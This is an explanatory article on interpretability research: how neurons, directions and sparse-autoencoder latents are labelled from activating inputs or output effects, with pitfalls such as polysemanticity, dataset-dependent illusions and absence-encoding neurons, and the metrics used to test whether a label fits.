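# Naming and interpreting learned units in neural networks without imposing human concepts

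## Units, features, latents and labels

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies what neural networks learn and why they behave as they do. Much of this research involves describing a network's components in words. Researchers pick a component, look at which inputs activate it or what happens when they alter it, and write a short phrase, called a label, such as "plural nouns", "the Golden Gate Bridge" or "desperate". Other people then use the label to reason about the model, and some use it to edit or monitor the model.

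People write the labels for what a network has learned, but they did not design what those labels describe. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), points out that engineers specify how a network learns, not what it learns. Training adjusts a very large set of numbers until the outputs are right, and the resulting categories may match English words closely, roughly, or not at all. Discussing how well a given label matches requires some technical terms, which researchers use somewhat inconsistently.

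### Activations, neurons and directions

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, forms weighted sums of them, and usually applies a nonlinear function to each sum, commonly ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) defines a neuron as one of these weighted sums, and its activation as the value it takes on a given input. A layer with $d$ neurons therefore turns every input into a point in a $d$-dimensional activation space. "Activation" can also mean the whole vector of $d$ numbers. A language model computes such a vector for every token (a word or piece of a word), so a sentence yields a sequence of vectors.

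A neuron is one axis of this space, but a researcher can also measure values along other lines. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) uses "direction" for any linear combination of the neurons in a layer. A direction is a list of weights $v$, one per neuron, and its activation on the vector $h$ is the dot product $v \cdot h$. The best-known example comes from word embeddings, which assign a vector to each word. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "woman" gives a gender direction, and adding it to the vector for "king" gives roughly the vector for "queen".

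Whether neurons deserve more attention than other directions depends on the architecture. Where a nonlinear function acts on each coordinate separately, it treats the axes differently from other directions, which somewhat favors features that line up with them. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) calls such axes a privileged basis. In a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, the layers communicate through a running total called the residual stream, and no operation singles out its axes. Rotating all its coordinates and undoing the rotation in the weights that read from it would produce a model that behaves identically but has entirely different axes. On that argument, a label for the 1,207th coordinate of the residual stream would describe an arbitrary choice of axes.

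"Unit" is a convenient word for any part of a network, or of a tool trained on the network, that produces one number per input and receives a label.

### Polysemanticity and superposition

A label describes some neurons well. In InceptionV1, an image classifier, Olah and colleagues found neurons that fire on curves with a radius of around 60 pixels, each neuron preferring one orientation. Besides collecting images that activated these neurons, they tested them on synthetic curves, and they rotated images and saw the activity shift to the neuron for the next orientation. They also set the weights of a curve detector by hand, and it behaved much like the original.

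The same network contains a neuron that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. When the researchers optimised an image to activate the neuron, they got whiskers and eyes, furry legs and shiny car fronts, with no shared shape. A neuron that responds to several seemingly unrelated things is called polysemantic. Language models also have such neurons. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a post on the Alignment Forum, cites a count by Geva and others of 3.6 identifiable patterns per neuron, on average, in a small language model. Barez and colleagues also require that interventions on the neuron's activation affect behaviour tied to each of the concepts. They add that the concepts appear unrelated "from a human perspective", which is a sensible qualification because researchers dispute whether polysemanticity belongs to the network or to the observer's categories.

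The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more features (properties of the input) than the layer has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues produced the effect in a very small network that had to compress five features of unequal importance into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were present most of the time, the trained network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity, with each feature usually absent, it represented four features as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon. Superposition causes interference because directions that are not at right angles overlap, so the presence of one feature looks like the faint presence of its neighbours. It therefore helps only when few features are present at once. Interference is much easier to limit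 in high-dimensional spaces, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the dimension.

If a layer carries more features than it has neurons, as in superposition, some neurons must respond to several features. But a neuron that responds to both cats and cars is not proof of superposition, because other causes could have produced it. Barez and colleagues stress that superposition in large language models is still a hypothesis, and they cite work by Lecomte and others (2024) in which polysemantic neurons formed even though there were enough neurons for every feature.

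### The sparse autoencoder

Suppose superposition does hold. The features then lie along directions that nobody knows in advance, and inspecting neurons one at a time will not find them. A sparse autoencoder is a small auxiliary network that researchers train on another network's activations in order to search for such directions. For an activation vector $\mathbf{x}$ with $n$ entries, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, write it as an encoder followed by a decoder:

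$$\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) = \sigma(E\,\mathbf{x} + b_E)$$

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = D\,\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) + b_D$$

The encoder uses a weight matrix $E$ to turn $\mathbf{x}$ into a much longer list $\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x})$ of $M$ numbers, none of them negative; $\sigma$ is ReLU or a relative of it. The decoder rebuilds $\mathbf{x}$ by adding up $M$ fixed directions, the columns of a second matrix $D$, each multiplied by its number in the list. The terms $b_E$ and $b_D$ are constant offsets. Training searches for weights and offsets that keep the following loss small:

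$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda\, S(\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}))$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, weighted by $\lambda$, penalizes using many directions at once. In early work $S$ was the sum of the entries of $\mathbf{f}$ (the L1 penalty), while Lieberum and colleagues count the nonzero entries (the L0 penalty). This choice affects the values people later interpret. An L1 penalty discourages large values as well as the use of many directions, so a direction can get a low value even when its feature is plainly present, as Barez and colleagues note.

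Each of the $M$ elements is a latent. The main Gemma Scope release, for Google's Gemma 2 models, has more than 400 autoencoders with over 30 million latents in total. Its 2025 successor covers Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, according to *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026).

An example with two input dimensions and three latents is small enough to work by hand. Ivanitskiy and colleagues represent three colours in a plane by giving red the direction $(1, 0)$, green $(-1/2, \sqrt{3}/2)$ and blue $(-1/2, -\sqrt{3}/2)$, which are 120 degrees apart. In our example, an autoencoder's decoder has learned exactly these directions, its encoder uses the same three as its rows, and its offsets are zero. The activation $\sigma$ is ReLU, and the penalty is the L0 count with $\lambda = 0.1$.

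| Colour | $\mathbf{x}$ | Before ReLU | Latents (red, green, blue) | $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | (1, 0) | (1, −0.5, −0.5) | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0) | 0.10 |
| Yellow: red 1, green 1 | (0.5, 0.87) | (0.5, 0.5, −1) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | (0.25, 0.43) | 0.45 |
| Salmon: red 1, green 2/3, blue 2/3 | (0.33, 0) | (0.33, −0.17, −0.17) | (0.33, 0, 0) | (0.33, 0) | 0.10 |

The latents recover pure red perfectly, because ReLU removes the interference. For yellow, the right two latents switch on, but at half the right strength, because the red and green arrows partly cancel. For salmon, the reconstruction is exact and the loss is as low as for pure red, but the latents wrongly represent a dark red with no green or blue in it. Salmon and that dark red occupy the same point in the plane, and the penalty favours the mixture of fewer colours. Ivanitskiy and colleagues note that a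 point in the plane determines the colour only if no colour mixes more than two of red, green and blue. So unless we assume that the features were sparse, a low loss does not show that the latents have found them.

The dictionary of directions also depends on the training data. If the data had consisted of full-strength yellows, magentas and cyans with hardly any pure primaries, three latents pointing at yellow, magenta and cyan would have reconstructed each of these colours with a single active latent, at a loss of 0.10 instead of 0.45. Pure red would then come out as half yellow plus half magenta. Labelling the first latent "yellow" would describe the autoencoder's dictionary correctly, but it would not show whether the network under study treats yellow as one thing or as red together with green.

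### Three senses of "feature"

Researchers have often conflated these things by calling them all "features". Lewis Smith's *'Feature' is overloaded terminology* separates three senses of the word. A feature may be an attribute of the input, such as being in English. It may be the pattern of activity with which a network represents that attribute. Or it may be an element of a discovery tool, such as entry 3242 in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary.

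Suppose someone trains an autoencoder, finds an element that is active on texts about the Golden Gate Bridge, and reports that the model has a Golden Gate Bridge feature. This is a true and modest claim if it is only about the autoencoder. Most readers, however, will take it to mean that the model itself represents the bridge and that the autoencoder has found that representation, which still has to be shown. Smith warns that this use of "feature" can beg the question of whether the autoencoder's elements are interpretable or useful. He suggests saying instead that the model uses a linear representation for a Golden Gate Bridge feature, and that a latent recovers it well. That claim can be wrong because the model has no such representation or because the latent captures it badly.

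His other example is numbers. The first question is whether a network has a localised representation of numbers. The second is what format that representation has, how many dimensions it takes up and where in the model it sits. A separate question is whether a particular autoencoder contains a latent that describes it well. A network might represent numbers along a curve through several dimensions. It would then have a localised representation of numbers, but the autoencoder could easily lack a latent that describes it well.

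For these reasons, the Google DeepMind team that built Gemma Scope, which includes Smith, reserved "latent" for the directions an autoencoder learns and kept "feature" for the property and the network's representation of it. According to a footnote in the Gemma Scope report, earlier papers, some by members of the same team, normally used "feature" for latents too.

### Concepts with and without names

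The word "feature" can lead people to assume that the property has a name. Elhage and colleagues considered defining features as the human-understandable concepts present in an input, but were unhappy with that definition. If AlphaFold, DeepMind's protein-folding system, had discovered a chemical structure that matters for folding, it might well be one that nobody yet understands, and it would be odd to deny that it was a feature.

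Barez and colleagues define a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information or knowledge that one can identify across different instances or contexts. "A dog" qualifies, and so does "financial institution", even though one needs the surrounding sentence to know that "bank" means it. A concept "need not admit a natural human description", so not every concept has to be interpretable by humans. A network may regularly use a machine concept that has no word, whereas a human concept has a word or could easily get one.

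The survey is not entirely consistent about this. It ties "feature" to human-interpretable concepts when it introduces the term, but its formal definition a few lines later drops that restriction. Tying the term to human concepts is an easy mistake to make, because a researcher who wants to show that two occasions involve the same unit of information will usually look for a description that covers both, and that description will be in a human language.

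### Three claims in one label

If a unit in a language model is labelled "plural nouns", the label may mean that plural nouns in the text activate the unit, that the unit makes the model more likely to output plural nouns, or that the network uses the unit to represent plurality. The label alone does not distinguish these claims, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

An input-based label describes the inputs that activate a unit, and a researcher supports it with a collection of inputs and the unit's activation on each. An output-based label describes the unit's effects, and supporting it takes an intervention such as steering, which means adding or removing the unit's direction during a run and seeing how the output changes. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) reports steering tests in which descriptions written from activating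 inputs failed to capture what the units did to the output. Descriptions based on outputs, such as the tokens that gain weight when one stimulates the unit, captured these effects better, and combining the two kinds did best overall. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) describes a latent that makes the model produce words associated with reputation but has no simple description in terms of its inputs. It is easy to construct the opposite case, a unit that reliably tracks plural nouns but that no later layer uses.

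How much the claim about representation adds depends on what "represent" means. In the weakest sense that *Use and usability* (2026) distinguishes, any internal state that carries information about something represents it, whether or not the information affects behaviour. A person's heart rate, for example, represents their excitement. In this sense, the claim adds almost nothing to a correlation with inputs. Harding's (2023) stricter criteria, set out in *Representation in large language models* (2025), are that the activations carry information about the property, the system uses that information to perform its task, and the activations can misrepresent the property. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) adopts all three.

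A list of activating inputs can meet only the information condition. The same is true of a successful probe, a small classifier that a researcher trains on the activations to predict a chosen property. Steering does not meet the use condition either, because the researcher sets the unit to values it may never reach on ordinary text, and an effect at those values need not be part of how the model normally works.

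The misrepresentation condition is contested. *Representation in large language models* leaves it out because a mostly inaccurate representation can still support reliable success within a narrow task, so accuracy and error do not by themselves explain success and failure. The condition still matters in practice when writing labels. Suppose the "plural nouns" unit is active on "dogs" and "cars" but also on "bus". The label is then false as a description of the inputs that activate the unit, and "words ending in s" would be better. It may still be true as a description of what the unit represents, if the network mistakenly represents "bus" as plural. More activating examples of the same kind will not settle which interpretation is right, but it would help to know whether the unit's activity on "bus" makes the model more likely to continue with "are".

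## How researchers label a unit from the inputs that activate it

Input-based labels are the most common kind. To write one, a researcher runs the network on a dataset, records the unit's activation on every input, and keeps the inputs with the highest values. A person or a language model then reads these inputs and writes a short phrase as the label. For the "plural nouns" unit, the reader might see twenty snippets with words like "dogs" and "cars" highlighted. The label can only describe something that occurs in the dataset, that the strongest examples share, and that the reader has words for. Since 2017, researchers have changed who reads the examples and how many units they label, which has changed where human categories enter the process.

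### A fixed list of concepts

The earliest large-scale method, introduced in *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017), labelled units in image classifiers using only concepts from a list drawn up in advance. The list came from Broden, a collection of images already labelled with what they show, in most cases down to the pixel. The method tested each unit against 1,197 concepts, including objects, parts of objects, scenes, materials, textures and colours.

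The method tests how well each unit outlines a concept in an image. The researchers ran all the images through the network and found the level that the unit's activation exceeds at only 0.5% of image locations. They then enlarged the unit's activation map to the size of the image. The locations above that level form a mask, which they compared with Broden's mask for each concept. The score is the area where the two masks overlap divided by the area that at least one of them covers, with both areas summed over the dataset. A unit counts as a detector for a concept if the score exceeds 0.04. If several concepts pass, the highest-scoring one becomes the label.

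The overlap threshold of 0.04 is low. Two masks of 1,000 pixels each would pass with only 77 pixels in common, because together they cover 1,923 pixels and 77 divided by 1,923 is just over 0.04. Bau and colleagues mainly wanted to compare networks, and they report that other thresholds change the number of detectors but not how the networks rank. Someone who relies on the word "lamp" to understand a particular unit needs a much closer match.

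Human categories enter this method through Broden, in which every concept corresponds to an English word. Its makers merged synonyms, dropped distinctions such as "left" and "top", and excluded 29 words they considered too general. A unit that responded only to left legs could at best get the label "leg". Bau and colleagues acknowledge that a unit will score poorly if its concept is missing from Broden, even if people would understand the concept immediately. For one unit in AlexNet, an early image classifier, the method chose "crosswalk" where a person had written "horizontal lines". Both labels fit a photograph of a crosswalk, but only "horizontal lines" would also fit a photograph of window blinds.

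Bau and colleagues also asked paid raters whether each label described most of the image patches that strongly activated a unit. In AlexNet's fifth convolutional layer, the raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of the labels written by people. In the first layer, they accepted 37% and 82%, respectively. The researchers attribute the low figure for automatic labels in the first layer to Broden's limited range of colours and textures, which early layers mostly respond to.

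### Free descriptions by GPT-4

A language model can write any phrase, so it does not need a list of labels to choose from. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to label neurons in GPT-2 XL, a much older and smaller model. They ran 60,000 random excerpts of 64 tokens through GPT-2 XL and recorded every neuron's activation on every token. They then gave GPT-4 excerpts that strongly activated a neuron, with one token per line and its activation beside it, and GPT-4 wrote a short explanation. In a separate step, GPT-4 used the explanation to predict the neuron's activations, and the researchers scored the explanation by how well the predictions matched the real activations.

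OpenAI's summary page of the same title reports that the team labelled all 307,200 neurons and that over 1,000 of the explanations, roughly one in 300, scored at least 0.8. The vast majority scored poorly, and most of the well-explained neurons were "not very interesting". *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, a 2023 audit, found high error rates even among the most confident explanations, so a high score did not guarantee accuracy.

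A poor score has several possible causes, and the score alone is not enough to tell which one applies. GPT-4 may have missed a simple pattern; people still wrote better explanations than it did. The neuron may be polysemantic, in which case no short phrase will cover it. Or, as OpenAI notes, the neuron may represent a single concept "that humans don't understand or have words for". Removing the fixed list made many more labels possible, but GPT-4 learned its vocabulary from human text, and requiring a short answer in English favours concepts that English can express briefly.

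### Labels for millions of latents

Sparse autoencoders greatly increased the number of units to label. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, by Gonçalo Paulo and colleagues, describes a pipeline for labeling them cheaply. The team collected activations on 10 million tokens of text, cut into pieces of 256 tokens. To label each autoencoder unit, or latent, they gave 40 snippets of 32 tokens to Llama 3.1 70B, marking the activating tokens and listing their activation strengths after each snippet. This costs about $200 per million latents. EleutherAI, the research group behind the pipeline, estimated in a blog post that earlier methods would have cost around $200,000 for 1.5 million latents.

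The dataset determines which latents get a label. In an autoencoder with 131,000 latents per layer, trained on Gemma 2 9B, Paulo and colleagues found that 15% of latents never activated on their sample of short text pieces and 30% activated no more than 200 times. When they used pieces of 1,024 tokens, the length used to train the autoencoder, only 5% never activated. When they kept the short pieces but switched to the Pile, a text collection closer to the training data, the figure fell to 1%. Most of the latents that never activated on the first sample could therefore be activated by text that the sample lacked or cut too short. Similarly, if a sample contains only some of the texts that activate a latent, the label will describe only those.

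The researchers then had to decide which examples to show. Using only the strongest examples often produced concise, specific labels that described those examples well but missed much of the latent's other activity. Sampling evenly from ten bands of activation strength sometimes produced labels too broad to mean much. A random sample of activating texts covered more varied cases, but the resulting labels sometimes described the strongest examples less well. The same latent can therefore get different labels depending on which examples are shown. The length of the snippets also matters. Paulo and colleagues expect the pipeline to do badly on latents that track something over a long passage, because no single 32-token snippet would show it.

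### Prompts and labels in 2025 and 2026

Many researchers now read labels on Neuronpedia, a public website where they can also browse units and the texts that activate them. The site offers several standard prompts for the explainer, the model that writes the labels. *oai_token-act-pair* is the 2023 prompt by Bills and colleagues, run with newer models. *np_token-act-pair-logits*, a version changed in May 2025, includes instructions to write more concise labels and leave out openings such as "phrases related to". *np_max-act* gives the explainer the top activating tokens and texts and, according to the site, "forces concise explanations".

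Some of these prompts also include evidence about outputs. Neuronpedia's *np_max-act-logits*, an attempt to replicate the labelling Anthropic used for attribution graphs, gives the explainer 24 tokens around each activation peak and the ten tokens whose logits the latent raises most. (Logits are the scores from which a language model computes next-token probabilities.) This partly addresses a limitation that OpenAI pointed out in 2023. A neuron that activates on periods might signal that a capital letter comes next or might count sentences, and the activating texts would look the same in both cases. But a three-word label based on both kinds of evidence doesn't show which parts came from the inputs and which from the outputs.

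Asking for a short label can change which inputs the label covers. On Neuronpedia, one latent in Llama 3.3 70B has the label "how questions" from one prompt and "questions that ask for an explanation of how something works or functions" from another. "How many people live in Peru?" fits the first label but not the second. Short labels also have no room for exceptions. Neuronpedia's *eleuther acts top20* includes a label for the suffix "-ers", as in "manufacturers" and "insurers", whose second sentence mentions "-er" words such as "torturer" and "perjurer". A three-word label would probably omit the "-er" words.

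An explainer model may propose patterns even when a latent's examples have little in common. Neuronpedia's *np_acts-logits-general* page lists recent labels, and for one latent the site stored the explainer's entire working instead of its answer. The working repeats the prompt's rules, which are to write 3 to 20 words, be specific, find patterns, avoid listing tokens, and not write "words related to". The latent's peak tokens included "Lookout", "alan", "something", "locked", "time" and "DIAG". The explainer produced one abstract formula after another, such as an entity plus a specification, or an event plus a consequence. A person might have concluded that the examples share nothing, but the instruction to find patterns discourages that answer. Explainers do sometimes decline to name a pattern. For one GPT-2 neuron, the label Neuronpedia displays is GPT-4 Turbo's reply that there was not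 enough information.

The explainer can also supply a category from general knowledge. In another example of an explainer's reasoning stored on Neuronpedia, the peak tokens were fragments such as "wydd" and "achta", and the latent promoted tokens related to Wales and Ireland. One activating text contained the Latin motto of the Isle of Man. The explainer used this as evidence for a label about Celtic languages and cultures, because the island has Celtic ties. The label may well be right, but the Latin text fits it only through a fact about the Isle of Man, and the evidence doesn't show that the network under study makes the same connection.

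Researchers use similar methods to name things other than neurons and latents. In *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) sorted the internal states of a model solving mathematics problems into 64 clusters, merged these into 12 groups, and had GPT-5.4 name each group from typical stretches of text. GPT-5.4 chose "disambiguation" for a group with stretches such as "Wait, we already added 6". The researchers fixed the number of groups before the naming, so the vocabulary had 12 entries regardless of how many distinct phases the model's reasoning had. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) changes the labeller instead, fine-tuning an explainer model to describe which inputs activate a feature.

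### Labels made of top tokens

A program can label a latent without a language model by collecting the tokens on which the latent peaks, counting them, and printing the most frequent ones. Bills and colleagues used a related method as a baseline, a lookup table that predicts a neuron's activation from the current token alone. Comparing neurons with such baselines helped them find less trivial ones, such as neurons for similes. Neuronpedia's pages also list tokens, but these are the tokens a latent promotes rather than those it peaks on. For one latent, the list has "descriptions", "description" and "synopsis" near the top. The same latent's written labels are "detailed explanations or descriptions within text", which names a theme, and "the term 'description' and its variations", which names a word.

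A list of tokens keeps the explainer's interpretation out of the label. On Neuronpedia, GPT-4o mini described a latent as active on the word "explain" and its variations, "indicating a focus on descriptions or clarifications". A token list would have omitted the second half, which is a guess about what the activity means. But the list also omits context, so a latent that is active on "stop" only after "don't" would be labeled "stop". When a latent is most active on word fragments, the list may be useless to a reader. For one latent on Neuronpedia, it would begin "itt, of, to, Q, Sho, Pak".

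Language models sometimes return bare lists as well. One label on the page for *np_acts-logits-general* is "Shakiness, Shakuntala, Shakadang, Shakshuka, Shakira", despite the rule against listing tokens. A token list postpones the choice of a human category until someone reads it. Most readers of this one will think "words starting with Shak", and they are probably right.

### What the strongest examples leave out

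One person's informal experiment compared two ways to label 40 latents from an autoencoder for Gemma 3 27B. Both based each label on only the five texts that activated the latent most. The first method gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the texts themselves. The second used a natural language autoencoder to turn the network's activations on those texts into descriptions, and gave Claude the descriptions instead. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced this kind of autoencoder, which is a pair of models.

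For latent 62551, the first method's label described tokens in the word "Redbubble", and common function words, in instructional text about Redbubble, an online print-on-demand marketplace. The second method's label described e-commerce product listings and selling guides. Both labels fit the three strongest examples reasonably well, since these were about earning money or setting up a shop on Redbubble. The fourth example looked like the FAQ of an online honey shop, which fits only the e-commerce label. Neither label fits the seventh, a release note for a software bug fix, or the eighth, an encyclopedia-style article about Veerappan, an Indian bandit.

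The experiment does not show whether the latent is polysemantic, whether it tracks some feature of layout or syntax that all these texts share, or whether its weaker activations are interference with no meaning of their own. The latent is unlikely to be typical, because the experimenter picked it from those whose two labels differed most. Still, a label written from the three strongest texts would already be wrong about the seventh and eighth. How much this matters depends on the use. Someone looking for texts about Redbubble could set a high threshold and ignore the weaker activations, but later layers of the network may also use them.

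Some units would be hard to label correctly even from a complete list of the texts or images that activate them. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing?*, study neurons that encode the absence of a concept. By their definition, a neuron does this if adding the concept to an input lowers its activation. With $z$ for the activation, $x$ for the rest of the input, and $C$ equal to 1 when the concept is present and 0 when it is not:

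$$z(x, C=1) < z(x, C=0)$$

To encode the absence of a concept, a neuron needs a negative connection from something that detects the concept, and a positive input from elsewhere that activates it when the concept is missing. Failing to respond to the concept is not enough. A cat detector is inactive on most pictures of cars, but adding a car to a picture of a cat need not reduce its activity.

Hesse and colleagues trained a small network to decide whether an image of coloured pixels contained a green one. The output for "no green pixel" learned a positive weight on red and blue pixels and a negative weight on green. The image patches that activated this output most therefore showed no green, and someone labelling it from those patches would write something like "red or blue pixels". But images of both classes contained 8 to 12 red or blue pixels, so their presence did not distinguish the classes.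 The green pixel did, but it appeared only in the patches that activated the output least.

Top examples cannot show that a concept suppresses a neuron, because the inputs that activate the neuron most are those with the least of that concept. Hesse and colleagues propose also searching for the inputs that minimise the activation. They measure it before ReLU, because afterwards a suppressed neuron and an unstimulated one can both have an activation of zero. Sparse autoencoder latents have the same difficulty because they are never negative.

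To test larger image classifiers, researchers took the 100 images that most activated each channel in the final layer and pasted a small patch into a random corner of each. The table gives the average activation, with random patches as a control for the disruption that any pasted patch causes.

| Network | No patch | Random patch | Least-activating patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 2.98 | 2.68 | 0.94 |
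| ResNet-50 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.03 |
| ViT-B/16 | −0.14 | −0.18 | −0.24 |

In the first two networks, the least-activating patches suppressed most of the activity. In the third, they reduced it by only 0.10, and a random patch reduced it by 0.04. Something in the patches therefore inhibits the channels, but these measurements don't establish whether it can be named. To investigate that, Hesse and colleagues inspected individual channels and found that patches from similar classes often suppressed channels important for one class. For example, a channel for Border Collies responded to the absence of features of Leonbergers, another dog breed.

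A "not" in an existing label does not necessarily mean that the concept suppresses the unit. An extension of Network Dissection by Mu and Andreas (2020) can produce labels that combine concepts with a logical NOT, which reflects where the concept and the unit's activity did not overlap in the dataset. When Hesse and colleagues pasted in patches of the negated concepts, the average activation in VGG19 was 2.51, almost the same as the 2.53 with random patches on the same channels.

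### One direction, several datasets

A label can fit all the top examples from one dataset well and then fail on another. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) found this in BERT, a language model from 2018. They gave it sentences from four collections and recorded the final-layer vector commonly used to represent a whole sentence. For neuron 221, the top sentences from any one of three collections would have supported a confident label, but each collection suggested a different one. In questions from Quora, the top sentences asked about the meaning of songs. In a question-answering dataset based on Wikipedia, they reported events and began with a date. In novels, they described people taking out objects such as a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie.

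The researchers annotated sets of ten sentences without knowing whether a set contained a neuron's top examples, the sentences that activated it most, or a random selection. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets of top examples, compared with 14% of the random sets. As with neuron 221, the patterns changed with the dataset, and a neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four datasets.

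Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to the geometry of BERT's activation space. Each collection of sentences occupies its own region of that space, so the sentences furthest along a given direction lie in a different region for each collection. The furthest few in one collection are often close together, and sentences that are close together tend to have similar meanings, so these few often share a topic even if the direction has nothing to do with it. The annotators also contributed. One found an average of 0.56 patterns per direction, and another found 1.6.

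Random directions produced the illusion about as often as neurons did, with both annotators finding patterns in 82% of the sets drawn from them. In AlexNet, by contrast, the number of distinct concepts with a matching unit fell by 80% when Bau and colleagues randomly rotated the fifth convolutional layer. One possible reason is that ReLU gives AlexNet's layer a privileged basis, whereas BERT's final-layer vectors have no ReLU to give them one. The labelling methods also differ. People who may name any pattern in ten sentences will find one in most directions, while matching units to a fixed list of concepts with a numerical threshold is less flexible.

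Some directions in BERT did keep a consistent association with particular words. The researchers divided each collection into five bands by a neuron's activation and checked whether a given word became steadily more or less frequent from band to band. Within a single collection, this held for 23% to 30% of the neuron-word pairs, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. It held in all four collections for only 1.9% of pairs, still far more than chance would produce. Most of the words were common ones, such as "can", "is" and "she", which an annotator reading ten sentences about songs would be unlikely to pick out. Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore recommend testing any interpretation on several datasets.

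## How a label is tested

Testing a label on several datasets is useful only with a rule for deciding whether it passes. A unit labeled "plural nouns" should be active on plural nouns and inactive on other words. To test this input-based label, a researcher collects new inputs, marks which ones contain a plural noun, and compares those marks with the unit's activations. Testing an output-based label requires an intervention such as steering. Both tests have many versions, and some popular ones can give a perfect score to a plainly wrong label.

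### Comparing activations with a concept

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) puts the evaluation methods of 19 earlier studies into a single framework, NeuronEval. For a given unit and dataset, the activation vector $a$ lists the unit's activation on each of the $n$ inputs, which can be whole images or texts, or smaller pieces such as pixels or tokens. For a given label, the concept vector $c$ lists whether each input has the concept, as 0, 1 or a value in between, such as the share of human raters who said yes. A metric turns the two vectors into one score.

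Several metrics require binary activations, so researchers choose a threshold and count everything above it as active. Let $A$ and $C$ be the binary vectors for the unit and the concept. Then $A \cdot C$ is the number of inputs that activate the unit and have the concept, $|A|$ is the number that activate the unit, and $|C|$ is the number that have the concept.

$$\text{recall} = \frac{A \cdot C}{|A|} \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{A \cdot C}{|C|} \qquad \text{IoU} = \frac{A \cdot C}{|A| + |C| - A \cdot C}$$

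IoU stands for intersection over union, the overlap score that Network Dissection computes over pixels. Correlation needs no threshold and uses the values themselves, with $\mu$ for a vector's mean and $\sigma$ for its standard deviation:

$$\text{correlation} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{(a_i - \mu_a)(c_i - \mu_c)}{\sigma_a\, \sigma_c}$$

Oikarinen and colleagues treat the label as a predictor of the unit's activity. Recall is therefore the share of activating inputs that have the concept, and precision is the share of inputs with the concept that activate the unit. People who think of a unit as a pet detector will take its recall to be the share of pets that activate it, which here is the precision.

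Their example is a neuron that is active only on pets. The dataset's six pictures show a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, so $A = (1,1,1,0,0,0)$. The table gives scores for four possible labels. Its first three scores come from Oikarinen and colleagues, and the correlations follow from the formula.

| Label | Concept vector | Recall | Precision | IoU | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
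| dog | (1,0,1,0,0,0) | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| cat | (0,1,0,0,0,0) | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.45 |
| pet | (1,1,1,0,0,0) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | (1,1,1,1,1,1) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | undefined |

"Pet" and "animal" both have perfect recall, because every picture that activates the neuron shows a pet, and "dog" matches "pet" on precision, because every dog activates the neuron. Only "pet" has a perfect IoU. The correlation for "animal" is undefined because all six pictures show animals, so the concept vector is constant. Adding six pictures of furniture to the dataset would make the correlation 0.58.

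No metric can distinguish two labels that have the same concept vector. "Domesticated animal" would also get a perfect score on these six pictures, and only adding a picture of something like a cow would distinguish it from "pet". The choice of dataset therefore limits which human concepts a test can rule out.

The framework also makes some older results easier to interpret. Bau and colleagues asked raters whether a label described the patches that most activated a unit, which measures something close to recall. The raters could not tell when a label was too broad, because they never saw the lamps that failed to activate a "lamp" unit.

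### Labels that are too broad or too narrow

Oikarinen and colleagues turned the pet example into two checks that any metric should pass. In the missing-labels test, they change a random half of the 1s in a unit's correct concept vector to 0s, which imitates a label that is too narrow. In the extra-labels test, they add 1s at random until there are twice as many, which imitates a label that is too broad. The score should fall both times. A metric passes if the score falls by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for more than 90% of units. It must meet this threshold both on real units, from eight vision and language settings, and on simulated units that match a concept perfectly.

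Only five of the 18 metrics passed both tests:

- Pearson correlation, the formula above
- cosine similarity
- intersection over union
- the F1 score, which is the harmonic mean of precision and recall
- AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve

Recall did not fall for any unit when there were extra labels, and precision fell for only 46% of the real units when labels were missing. Plain accuracy, the share of inputs on which the label and unit agree, did badly on both tests.

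Most of the failures come from rare units. Neuronpedia lists one latent that is active on 0.011% of tokens, so a prediction that it is never active would be right 99.989% of the time. Broadening a perfect label for this latent until half of the tokens it covers are wrong would lower its accuracy by only 0.00011, far too little to count in the test, but would lower its IoU from 1 to 0.5. Sparse autoencoders are trained to have latents that are rarely active, so accuracy is a particularly poor metric for them.

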